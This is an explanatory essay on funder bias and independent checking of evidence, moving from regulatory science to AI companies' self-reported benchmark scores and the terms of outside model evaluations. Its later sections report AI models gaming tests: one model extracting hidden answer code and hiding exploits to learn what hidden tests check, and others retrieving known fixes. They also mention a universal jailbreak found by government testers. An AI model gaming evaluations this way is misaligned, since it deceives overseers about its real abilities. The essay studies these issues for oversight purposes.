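| Share of negative results turned positive | Adopt without checking | Check first, then adopt what passes | What the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +62 | +62 | 0 |
| 10% | +12 | +38 | 26 |
| 20% | −20 | +22 | 22 |
| 50% | −73 | −3 | 0 |

With these payoffs, the ministry should adopt the course only if the probability that it works is above two-thirds. If the sponsor has no influence on the results, the ministry can adopt without a check. If influence turns half of the negative results positive, even a course that passes the check is too unlikely to work to justify adoption, and the ministry needs a new trial by a separate team. The check is worth most, about 32, when influence turns around 13 percent of negative results positive, which is when the ministry would otherwise find it hardest to decide. Money spent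 on a check is wasted if the ministry would reject the course or adopt it whatever the checker found, so a more thorough check is not always better value.

The model leaves out false alarms. If the checker also wrongly rejects 10 percent of the honest positives, the gain at 20 percent influence falls from 22 to 18.

How thorough a check is worth paying for depends on the scale of the programme. If one unit is £50,000, a national programme that works is worth £5 million, and the ministry should pay up to about £1.1 million for the check. That would easily cover a reanalysis, but perhaps not a large new trial. For a programme in a single town, with a unit of £500, the check is worth only £11,000.

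### Judging the method instead of the funder

A final verdict on a study should depend on its design and data, not on who paid for it, and many researchers therefore object to any rule that singles out sponsored studies. But readers can't fully judge a study's methods from what they are given, and the usual quality checklists miss a good deal.

UCSF PRHE's *Scientific Integrity* (2025), a policy paper from a University of California programme on reproductive health and the environment, suggests that the EPA count industry funding as one of several risks of bias, without excluding industry studies. That seems reasonable for a study that nobody has checked. After a proper check, the funder's identity should count for much less, because the check replaces a guess about bias with evidence. It is more useful to let funding influence which studies are checked than to permanently discount their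 results. Glantz, in *National Academies of Science, Engineering and Medicine publishes informative report*, points out that the 2023 workshop record does not explain how regulators should allow for bias in the studies that companies submit.

Others reply that charities and governments have interests too. The UCSF paper gives the same answer as Lisa Bero, but that answer doesn't cover a government department with a single preferred result. In 2025 the US Energy Department produced a report that played down the scientific consensus on climate change. The Wildlife Society's *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump’s climate agenda* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that the energy secretary had skirted the law in assembling the small group of like-minded scientists who wrote it. Rules on checking should apply to ministries and charities as well as companies, in proportion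 to what they stand to gain.

### When waiting costs lives

A check takes time, and patients may die while a working drug waits. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo weighed the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones. For pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, they calculated a best false-positive threshold of 27.9 percent, compared with the standard 2.5 percent.

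The parenting-course model partly supports them. Suppose approving a working cancer drug gains 100 but approving a useless one loses only 10, because the patients have no alternative. At 20 percent influence, approving without a check gains 56.0 and checking first gains 56.2. Almost any delay would cancel the difference. A check after approval would still be useful, because it could get a useless drug withdrawn sooner.

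But a threshold of 27.9 percent would also encourage companies to test useless drugs. A company would gain on average by running a $50 million trial of one if approval were worth more than $179 million. Bates and colleagues object that a later version of this analysis ignores how companies would react. Their objection also applies to drugs for fatal diseases, because these can be very profitable. An approval that expires unless a second trial succeeds would address both concerns, if the regulator enforces it.

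### Demands for checking as a way to block rules

Companies have also called for stricter checking to stop regulation that would cost them money. In the 1990s, when governments were starting to restrict smoking indoors, the tobacco industry campaigned for "sound science" in policy. It worked with other business groups, including the American Petroleum Institute, to seek federal laws that would set criteria epidemiological studies had to meet before regulators could use them, and that would give the public access to research data. The criteria the industry wanted would have excluded most of the evidence against secondhand smoke, although both measures sound like ordinary good practice.

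The EPA proposed a rule of this kind in April 2018 and adopted it in January 2021, in the last weeks of the first Trump administration. Conservatives and industry groups had long wanted to end the use of studies whose data outsiders could not see, according to E&E News' *Judge scraps Trump’s ‘secret science’ rule*. Among studies of how the dose of a pollutant relates to its effects, the rule would have made the EPA give more weight to those whose data were available for independent validation. The head of the agency could grant exemptions.

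The rule lasted less than a month. As the EPA's *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021) explains, the agency had relied on its "housekeeping" authority, which covers only internal procedure, to issue the rule. On 27 January a federal court in Montana held that the rule determined outcomes, because it dictated how much the EPA could rely on particular evidence. The EPA, by then under President Biden, asked the court to strike down the rule, and the court did so on 1 February. The court's decision concerned the authority to make such a rule and left open whether the rule was a good idea.

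Raw data are valuable, but requiring studies to make them public is a poor rule. Studies of pollution and health often rely on private medical records, which outsiders can still check in confidence, as they did for the Six Cities study. A rule should give full credit for a check like that.

A demand for more proof also has opposite effects in different fields. It protects patients from useless drugs, because a drug stays off the market until its maker proves that it works, but it protects polluters, because a pollutant usually stays in the air until somebody proves that it is harmful. Tetenov's argument for strict tests also fits pollution limits poorly. It assumes that whoever submits the evidence profits when the regulator accepts it, but a university team doesn't make a billion dollars when the EPA tightens a limit. The companies that would have to obey the limit have that much at stake,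 so a rule designed to counter financial interests would examine their studies at least as closely as the university's.

### The 2025 order on "Gold Standard Science"

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", that lists nine principles, including that research should be reproducible, open about error, impartially peer reviewed and free of conflicts of interest. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration promised 'gold standard science.' Scientists say they got fool's gold* (2026) says any scientist would endorse the principles. Nine agencies' plans for carrying out the order mostly reinforce existing policies, according to WashU Libraries' *Federal Agencies Respond to “Gold Standard Science” Executive Order*.

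Many published results do not hold up when others check them, a real problem that supporters of the order can point to. Ian Banks of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation told AIP, which reports on science policy, that solving it will require a change in scientific culture. The White House says the order will stop political agendas from corrupting policy.

Most of the criticism concerns who applies the principles. The order cancelled the Biden administration's scientific integrity policies. According to The Daily Climate's *Trump’s “gold standard science” order gives politics control over public health*, David Michaels and Wendy Wagner argued in *Science* that the order lets political appointees override agency scientists. An appointee who wants to weaken a rule can then decide that the evidence for it doesn't meet the principles.

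A case at the EPA suggests that this is a serious risk. In March 2026 the agency cited gold standard science when it proposed to loosen limits on ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression* (Gehrke and Pacenza, 2026) reports that the newer studies suggesting the gas is less toxic came from industry consultants, funded by the American Chemistry Council and others. Gehrke and Pacenza work for a group that tracks what the administration removes from government websites, and they oppose the change. But if they are right about the funding, the EPA gave extra weight to the kind of study that most needs an outside check.

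The other case is IRIS, the EPA programme that has assessed the toxicity of chemicals since 1985. The agency kept it apart from the offices that write regulations, partly to protect it from industry influence. According to Salon's *A huge setback* (2026), the EPA's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, sent a memo telling offices to review their use of IRIS's more than 500 assessments and giving future assessments to the offices that write the rules. Fotouhi used to represent companies accused of toxic pollution. The EPA says he has met his ethics obligations and that any change to a standard must still go through a public process. Reviewing old assessments is sensible in itself, but having the offices that write the rules also judge the evidence makes new assessments less independent.

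The phrase "gold standard" can also mislead. It usually refers to randomised trials, which suit questions about whether a drug works. Mother Jones' *The Problem With Trump Promoting “Gold Standard Science”* (2026) argues that the right method depends on the question, and that nobody could ethically assign people to breathe ethylene oxide for 20 years. The order does not require randomised trials, so its effect depends largely on how officials interpret it.

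A fair checking rule would have three safeguards against this kind of use. Officials would choose which studies to check by what is at stake, or at random, before anyone knows which side the result will help. They would check both sides' evidence in the same way. And an existing health rule would stay in force until a check found a fault, instead of lapsing because nobody had done a check.

### Rules that match the check to the stakes

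Some governments already vary the amount of checking with the importance of the evidence. In 2002 the White House budget office issued guidelines on the quality of information that federal agencies publish. Information counts as "influential" if it will have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. Agencies must be open enough about the data and methods behind influential statistics and research for qualified outsiders to reproduce the results. If privacy or trade secrets prevent this, the agency must instead do especially rigorous tests of whether the results hold under other assumptions. This approach handles confidential health records better than the 2021 rule did. Rules with suspect origins aren't always bad, as these guidelines carried out a law that a lobbyist with tobacco-industry clients had helped to write.

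A 2004 bulletin from the same office also required peer review of influential scientific information, but let the agency choose the type. "Highly influential" assessments, such as those that could affect the economy by more than $500 million in a year, need a stricter review, and the agency must publish the reviewers' report and its own response. The UCSF paper criticizes the EPA for starting to replace panel discussions of chemical assessments with letters from individual reviewers. Reviewers don't redo the analysis in either format.

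The UK Treasury published the Aqua Book, its guidance on government analysis, in 2015. Three years earlier, the transport department had cancelled a competition to run the West Coast railway after finding mistakes in its own calculations. No outside sponsor was involved, so governments need checks on their own work too. The Aqua Book calls for checking in proportion to the complexity of the work and the damage that a mistake could do. A simple, low-risk spreadsheet may need only the analyst's own tests and a colleague's review, while a complex model behind a major decision may need an outside audit. The Aqua Book separates verification, which checks whether the calculation is correct, from validation, which checks whether it was the right calculation for the question. Validation is the check that would catch a sponsor's slanted design, because the calculations in such a study can be correct.

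Both governments look at how much damage a mistake could do. Neither set of rules pays much attention to how much the sponsor would gain from one, or to which fault is most likely. Adding those two considerations would lead to choices like these:

| Study | Main worry | Sensible check |
|---|---|---|
| Company's trial of a very profitable drug | Luck, or a slanted design | A second trial designed by another team |
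| Contractor's tests behind dozens of generic medicines | Invented data | Unannounced audits of the contractor |
| Developer's own trial of a national school programme | Selective analysis | Reanalysis before a small contract, and a new trial before a large one |
| University study behind an expensive pollution limit | Result depends on the statistical model | Confidential reanalysis while the limit stays in force |

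A regulator could check smaller studies at random. Suppose it checks one in five and catches 70 percent of the manipulation in those. A sponsor who manipulates a result then has a 14 percent chance of being caught, so to deter manipulation the penalty has to be more than six times what the sponsor would gain by getting away with it. If the regulator checked every study, a penalty of less than half the gain would be enough. Random checks save a lot of money, but they deter manipulation only if the penalties are heavy and the regulator is willing to impose them.

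## AI companies' own test results against outside tests

Cochrane measured the funding effect for drugs and devices as a ratio of 1.27, but nobody seems to have done the same for AI evaluations. One reason is that there are few outside results to count. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews technical reports on 40 open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, and only eight of the reports include any evaluation by a third party. Twenty-two copy some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, where the test conditions may have been different. Only eight give scores from rerunning the rival models under a single setup.

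Most of the evidence comes from individual cases where a company and an outsider tested similar models, or where someone tested one model under two sets of conditions. Many of these cases attracted attention because the numbers looked odd, so averaging them would probably exaggerate the usual gap. But they show which testing choices can change a score, and by how much.

### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, scores models partly by how many moves they need compared with people. People can solve every game, but they also waste moves, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

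OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to ARC Prize's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old history instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

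In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on unpublished games with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface and leaves the model to write its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer has built. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

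| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort, and 62.7 percent with maximum effort and without those features. The higher-scoring run also cost less ($18,817, against $26,098).

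ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself, so Astra's 99.9 percent is an outside result, and OpenAI quoted it correctly at the launch. But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories, including its own, compared that score with the 7.8 percent that the older model, Sol, scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, 8 times Sol's score instead of 13 times.

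The right harness depends on the question. Someone comparing companies' models wants the same conditions for all of them, while a customer who will use OpenAI's memory features wants to know how the model performs with them. OpenAI is right that a plain harness can understate a model trained to keep its reasoning, but it is unfair to compare one company's best setup with a rival's plain one. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level when run in a harness Nvidia built. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels, which seems the best solution.

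A test of dangerous abilities needs the stronger harness, because a hacker will use whatever works best, though a weaker one would suit a company that wants to release its model.

### More attempts and private versions

A developer can also raise a model's score by letting it try each task several times. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 solved 72.5 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The score rose to 79.4 percent when the model made several attempts in parallel, a filter discarded those that broke existing tests, and another model picked the best of the rest. Anthropic published both figures, but a company that published only the higher one would gain about seven points on a rival that allowed one attempt per task.

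Private testing gives a company several tries at the whole benchmark. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues analysed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few providers could test many versions in private and release only the best performer. According to The Decoder, Meta tested 27 versions between January and March 2025, Google 10 and Amazon 7.

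When a company tests several versions of a model, the highest-rated one will usually look better than it is, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each rating has a 95 percent margin of error of 20 points either way, and a company tests 27 identical models. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. With ten models, it will be about 16 points too high.

Arena objected that any provider may submit as many private versions as capacity allows, and that the rating differences between identical models were ordinary noise. In one of the researchers' examples, two copies of a model were rated 1069 and 1054, and Arena is right that chance could easily explain a 15-point gap. But a company that keeps the best of many tries benefits from chance, so this objection doesn't answer the main complaint. The researchers had an interest too, since several of them worked for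 Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

If a model keeps collecting votes after its release, the part of its rating that came from luck will fade. More votes would not have corrected Meta's rating, because Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 chatbot optimised for the Arena, as it acknowledged after criticism from users. The ordinary version, called Maverick, did much worse. Under a policy that Arena updated in April 2026, the leaderboard lists only models that are generally available to the public. This stops a company from being ranked on a version nobody can use, but it doesn't limit how many versions the company tries first.

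### FrontierMath and the announced score of o3

The research institute Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch planned to hold back.

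Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its funder, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to do so publicly. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it used the benchmark to present its o3 model in December. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement, and Epoch replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

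OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25 percent of the problems, while Epoch said that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2 percent (Fortune, 2025). Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's figure but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-back problems (The Decoder). In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10 percent (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

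The difference between OpenAI's and Epoch's results for o3 has simpler explanations than OpenAI training the model on the answers. The December model was an earlier version. OpenAI also used a setting with a lot of computing power, and it may have tested on an older set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

Scores fell similarly on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier puzzle benchmark, where ARC Prize had verified the December scores itself. The preview version of o3 scored 76 percent with limited computing power and 88 percent with much more. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released version scored 41 percent on its low setting and 53 percent on medium. ARC Prize reported that OpenAI had confirmed the two were different models. The FrontierMath gap is therefore probably due more to differences between the model OpenAI demonstrated and the one it later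 sold than to cheating.

The held-back problems could directly test whether a model was trained on the solutions, since such a model would do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the other 50. But if a model solves about a quarter of the problems, its score on 50 of them has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the comparison could reveal only a large difference. OpenAI also receives the text of the 50 problems and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

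Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update to the benchmark addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Before the update, even a careful outside tester would have marked some answers against a faulty key.

Company and outside figures can agree very closely on the corrected version. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest problems, and *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) gives 97.6 percent. The difference is only rounding, since 40 correct answers on Tier 4's 41 private problems is 97.6 percent. This agreement makes an exaggerated score unlikely, but both figures come from the same questions, so it cannot rule out that a model learned from problems OpenAI can see.

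A benchmark of new problems avoids that worry as long as the problems stay new. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, an outside mathematics test that used previously unseen problems. Castelvecchi was writing in June, before the release of Astra.

### OpenAI checks the coding tests

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from real open-source projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and automated tests check whether its fix works. OpenAI produced this version of the benchmark in 2024 by having software engineers remove faulty tasks from a larger set.

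In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent), or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features it had not requested.

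A model that had not seen the tasks or their repairs in training would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84 percent. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three reproduced details of some of the task descriptions or original repairs, which they could have learned only in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

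OpenAI had an interest in the result, since the benchmark ranks its own models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record of 80.9 percent. The audit also looked mainly at tasks that o3 had trouble with. Tests that wrongly reject good answers are concentrated among those tasks, while tests that wrongly accept bad answers will mostly be among the tasks that models pass, so an audit of failures will tend to find reasons to raise scores. Still, OpenAI published examples that anyone can check against the public code, including leaks in its own model.

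OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. This time OpenAI screened the full public set automatically, and five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks flagged as suspicious. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the engineers considered 249 tasks broken, while a parallel review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

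Some models scored above 70 percent on the benchmark even though about 30 percent of its tasks are broken, partly because some of the tests are so lax that an incomplete fix passes. Models can also find the answer instead of working it out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

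Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, tried to measure this. According to a blog post from Hyrax (2026), Cursor found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from those records or the web in 63 percent of its successes. When Cursor blocked both routes, the pass rate fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. Failing all the tasks where it had retrieved the fix would have cut the rate to 32 percent, so the model could evidently solve many of them without looking up the fix. Cursor competes with Anthropic, but its own model's score dropped by a similar amount.

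### Which numbers reach the announcement

A company chooses which tests and settings to feature when it presents a model, and it can revise the figures afterwards. The Next Web reported that Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found that five figures had changed. Astra's listed hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 to 2 percent and then back to 4.2. The FrontierMath score listed for a competing model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8 to 78 percent and later to 83.

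Some of the changes helped Anthropic's models. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the version, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data company, said scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and he suggested that companies explain what changed. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticized what they call "benchmaxxing", in which companies rerun tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. They also found that the system card did not give the number of items in OpenAI's internal hallucination test.

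The ARC-AGI-3 figure is another example of selection. Journalists who saw the announcement in advance read 98.6 percent, Astra's score at maximum effort, but the published version used 99.9 percent, its score at the high setting. The difference is small here, but on a benchmark where scores vary more between settings, reporting the best of six could raise the result substantially.

Independent testers make similar choices. At Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis scored it at 61 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. That was no better than the model it replaced and five points behind Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis then rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private questions. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) reports that Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53. An outside ranking can change by several places depending on which tasks the testers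 include.

Companies' claims about safeguards often have no outside test result for the version on sale. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 safeguards against misuse for hacking. In six hours its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw and that its own tests showed the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks it knew about. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test whether the final version worked. The flaw may well be fixed, but the public has only OpenAI's tests to rely on.

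### Trials of coding assistants

Randomised trials of whether AI tools make programmers faster look at first like better evidence of a funding effect. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. Most of the team worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. They asked 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server, which took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without. Cui, Demirer and colleagues, some of them also from Microsoft, pooled three larger trials of Copilot, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company. Developers with access to the tool completed 26 percent more tasks.

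METR, a nonprofit that also evaluates models from OpenAI and Anthropic, reported in July 2025 that AI had instead slowed programmers down. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 percent longer when allowed AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

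Comparing these trials does not isolate the effect of funding, because they also differ in their participants, tasks, tools and outcomes. A freelancer writing a small program from scratch has much more to gain from suggestions than somebody who has maintained the same large project for years. The Copilot of 2022 and the chat tools of early 2025 are different products. Finishing more tasks in a week is also a different outcome from finishing one task sooner.

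METR's follow-up shows how much the result can change without a change of sponsor. METR began a new trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that ten programmers from the original group now took 18 percent less time with AI (with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), while 47 new ones took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include no effect.

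METR considered these figures unreliable. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were likely the tasks where AI helps most, so the trial probably understates the benefit. Lower pay may also have changed who took part.

Some companies also publish unwelcome results. In January 2026 Anthropic reported a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who used an AI assistant scored 17 points lower on a later quiz. They finished only slightly sooner, and that time difference could easily be due to chance. Measuring the effect of funding would require a vendor-funded team and an independent team to test the same tool in the same months, on similar programmers and tasks.

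### What a real comparison would need

Benchmarks are a better place than trials of programmers to look for a funding effect, because outsiders can repeat them cheaply. Two papers provide some of the groundwork. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes labelling each published score as reported by the developer, a third party or both together, and flagging scores that only the developer has reported. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) rates how much detail first-party and third-party evaluations give on matters such as bias, though a detailed report can still contain a flattering score.

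The comparison should start with pairs of scores for the same model on the same edition of a benchmark, one from the company and one from an outsider. For each pair, researchers would record the harness, the reasoning effort and the number of attempts. They would then rerun a sample of the tests with each side's settings. If the outsider reproduces the company's score with the company's settings, the gap comes from the settings. If not, the company may have tested a different version or kept its best run.

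A comparison would need to count coding and mathematics scores separately from tests of dangerous abilities, since averaging the two could hide opposite biases. Companies' scores for competitors' models would also be useful. If companies test those models with weaker harnesses, the scores they report should be lower than outsiders' scores for the same models.

Without bias, the company's score would be higher than the outside score in about half of the pairs. If it is really higher in 70 percent, a study of about 47 pairs would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias. In practice the study would need more pairs, because errors in one company's scores tend to go in the same direction.

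Unpublished results are harder to check. An outsider can rerun a published benchmark but can't know how many versions or tests the company tried before choosing which score to report. EU food law addresses a similar problem by requiring companies and laboratories to announce studies before they start. AI companies could likewise register the evaluations they plan for each model, so readers could compare the register with the system card.

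## What outside evaluators of AI companies may see and publish

A register of planned evaluations would show readers which tests a company ran but didn't report. It would help less with claims that don't rest on test scores. When an AI company writes that its models can't yet do its research without people, or that its staff would notice a model misbehaving, the evidence is in internal logs, staff surveys and unreleased models. An outsider can check such a claim only if the company gives them access, on terms the company sets.

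### Claims that rest on private evidence

Anthropic makes claims of this kind in its risk reports, which assess how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. It published one on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that software filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on 133 million contractor conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Someone testing Anthropic's public products could not have discovered this.

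An earlier risk report, from February 2026, had a section on the danger that AI takes over much of the work of building better AI, so that new abilities arrive faster than anyone can make them safe. METR, the nonprofit that ran the trial of experienced programmers, reviewed that section and judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the results were little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. The programmers in METR's own trial, for example, believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially, which turned out to be an important omission.

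METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's report contained no specific redactions on which the company wanted comment. However, the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence from a survey, internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but it did not examine whether the company was right to leave it out. A report can therefore be impossible to check even when nothing in it is blacked out. Readers can see from a redaction that something is missing, but they may not notice this when a report summarizes an unpublished survey in one sentence.

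Outside evaluators may also review a document that the public has never seen. Before METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic gave it an unredacted version dated 11 February, and on 3 March gave it a newer one. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the newer one, and promised an updated review if any other change materially affected its opinion. It also published an appendix on how its two reviews differed. This approach is sensible, but it is a lot to follow for a reader who only wants to know whether the model is safe.

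### Terms that decide what a check is worth

OpenAI describes its independent testing as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods to reach a claim about a particular ability. For its GPT-5 model, it coordinated outside tests in areas such as long-running autonomous work, deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory experiments. An evaluator in such a scheme can choose its methods freely even when the scope of its work excludes other questions, such as whether staff follow the company's security rules.

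Evaluators need time because first impressions of a company's internal data are often wrong. An evaluator with a few days will run the tests it already has, but one with months can ask for more data when the first batch doesn't make sense.

Access covers both the model and the records around it. A company that chooses which employees the evaluator interviews can steer the evaluator towards optimists, and one that can reject members of the evaluator's team can keep out a known sceptic. The company's staff usually prepare the data, so an honest mistake in the extract will carry over into the evaluator's results, as happened to academics who used data Facebook supplied.

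A redaction right is the company's contractual power to remove non-public information from the evaluator's report. The evaluator may or may not have the right to tell readers that the company removed something.

A rough calculation shows how much that matching right is worth. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and an evaluator correctly flags 80 of them but also mistakenly flags about 45 of the 900 safe ones. The other 875 reports are reassuring. Suppose also that nobody has tested another 1,000 models, equally risky on average.

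| What the company can do | What readers see | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A reassuring report | 2.3% |
| Block alarming reports, but the evaluator may announce this | A notice that the company blocked a report | 64% |
| Block alarming reports, and the evaluator must keep quiet | Nothing, as for an untested model | 16% |
| Get a quarter of the alarming reports softened into reassuring ones | A reassuring report | 4.4% |

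A notice that a report was blocked is thus nearly as alarming as the report itself would have been. If the evaluator cannot disclose the block, the same model looks only slightly worse than an average one. Softening is harder to spot because each reassuring report looks normal, and it nearly doubles the share of dangerous models among those with reassuring reports.

Companies also have innocent reasons to hold back a report, such as protecting trade secrets. If they block a quarter of the reassuring reports too, the chance of danger after a notice is only 25 percent, not 64 percent. The evaluator should therefore be able to add to the notice whether its conclusions depended on what the company removed.

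METR had a right of this sort in its assessment of risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies decided which non-public information it could disclose. METR states at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where the report notes otherwise, its conclusions did not depend on information the companies had redacted. Readers can't see the redacted evidence, but they know roughly how much they are missing.

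### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had more control over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It gave METR the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it writes before it answers. OpenAI added a guide to its harness and updated answers to METR's questionnaire on risk. In return, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's text before publication.

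METR (2026) explains these terms in a note to the evaluation. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, not approving conclusions. METR says it changed no conclusions and softened nothing because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

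The informal understanding seems to have worked, but the findings in that case were not very damaging to OpenAI. The legal right would matter most if they were. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, so it can't lose a fee by annoying one of them. But it can lose access, which would hurt an evaluator about as much.

The evaluation also shows how quickly a test can push an evaluator back onto the company's own evidence. METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with METR's own harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check. The estimate depends almost entirely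 on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

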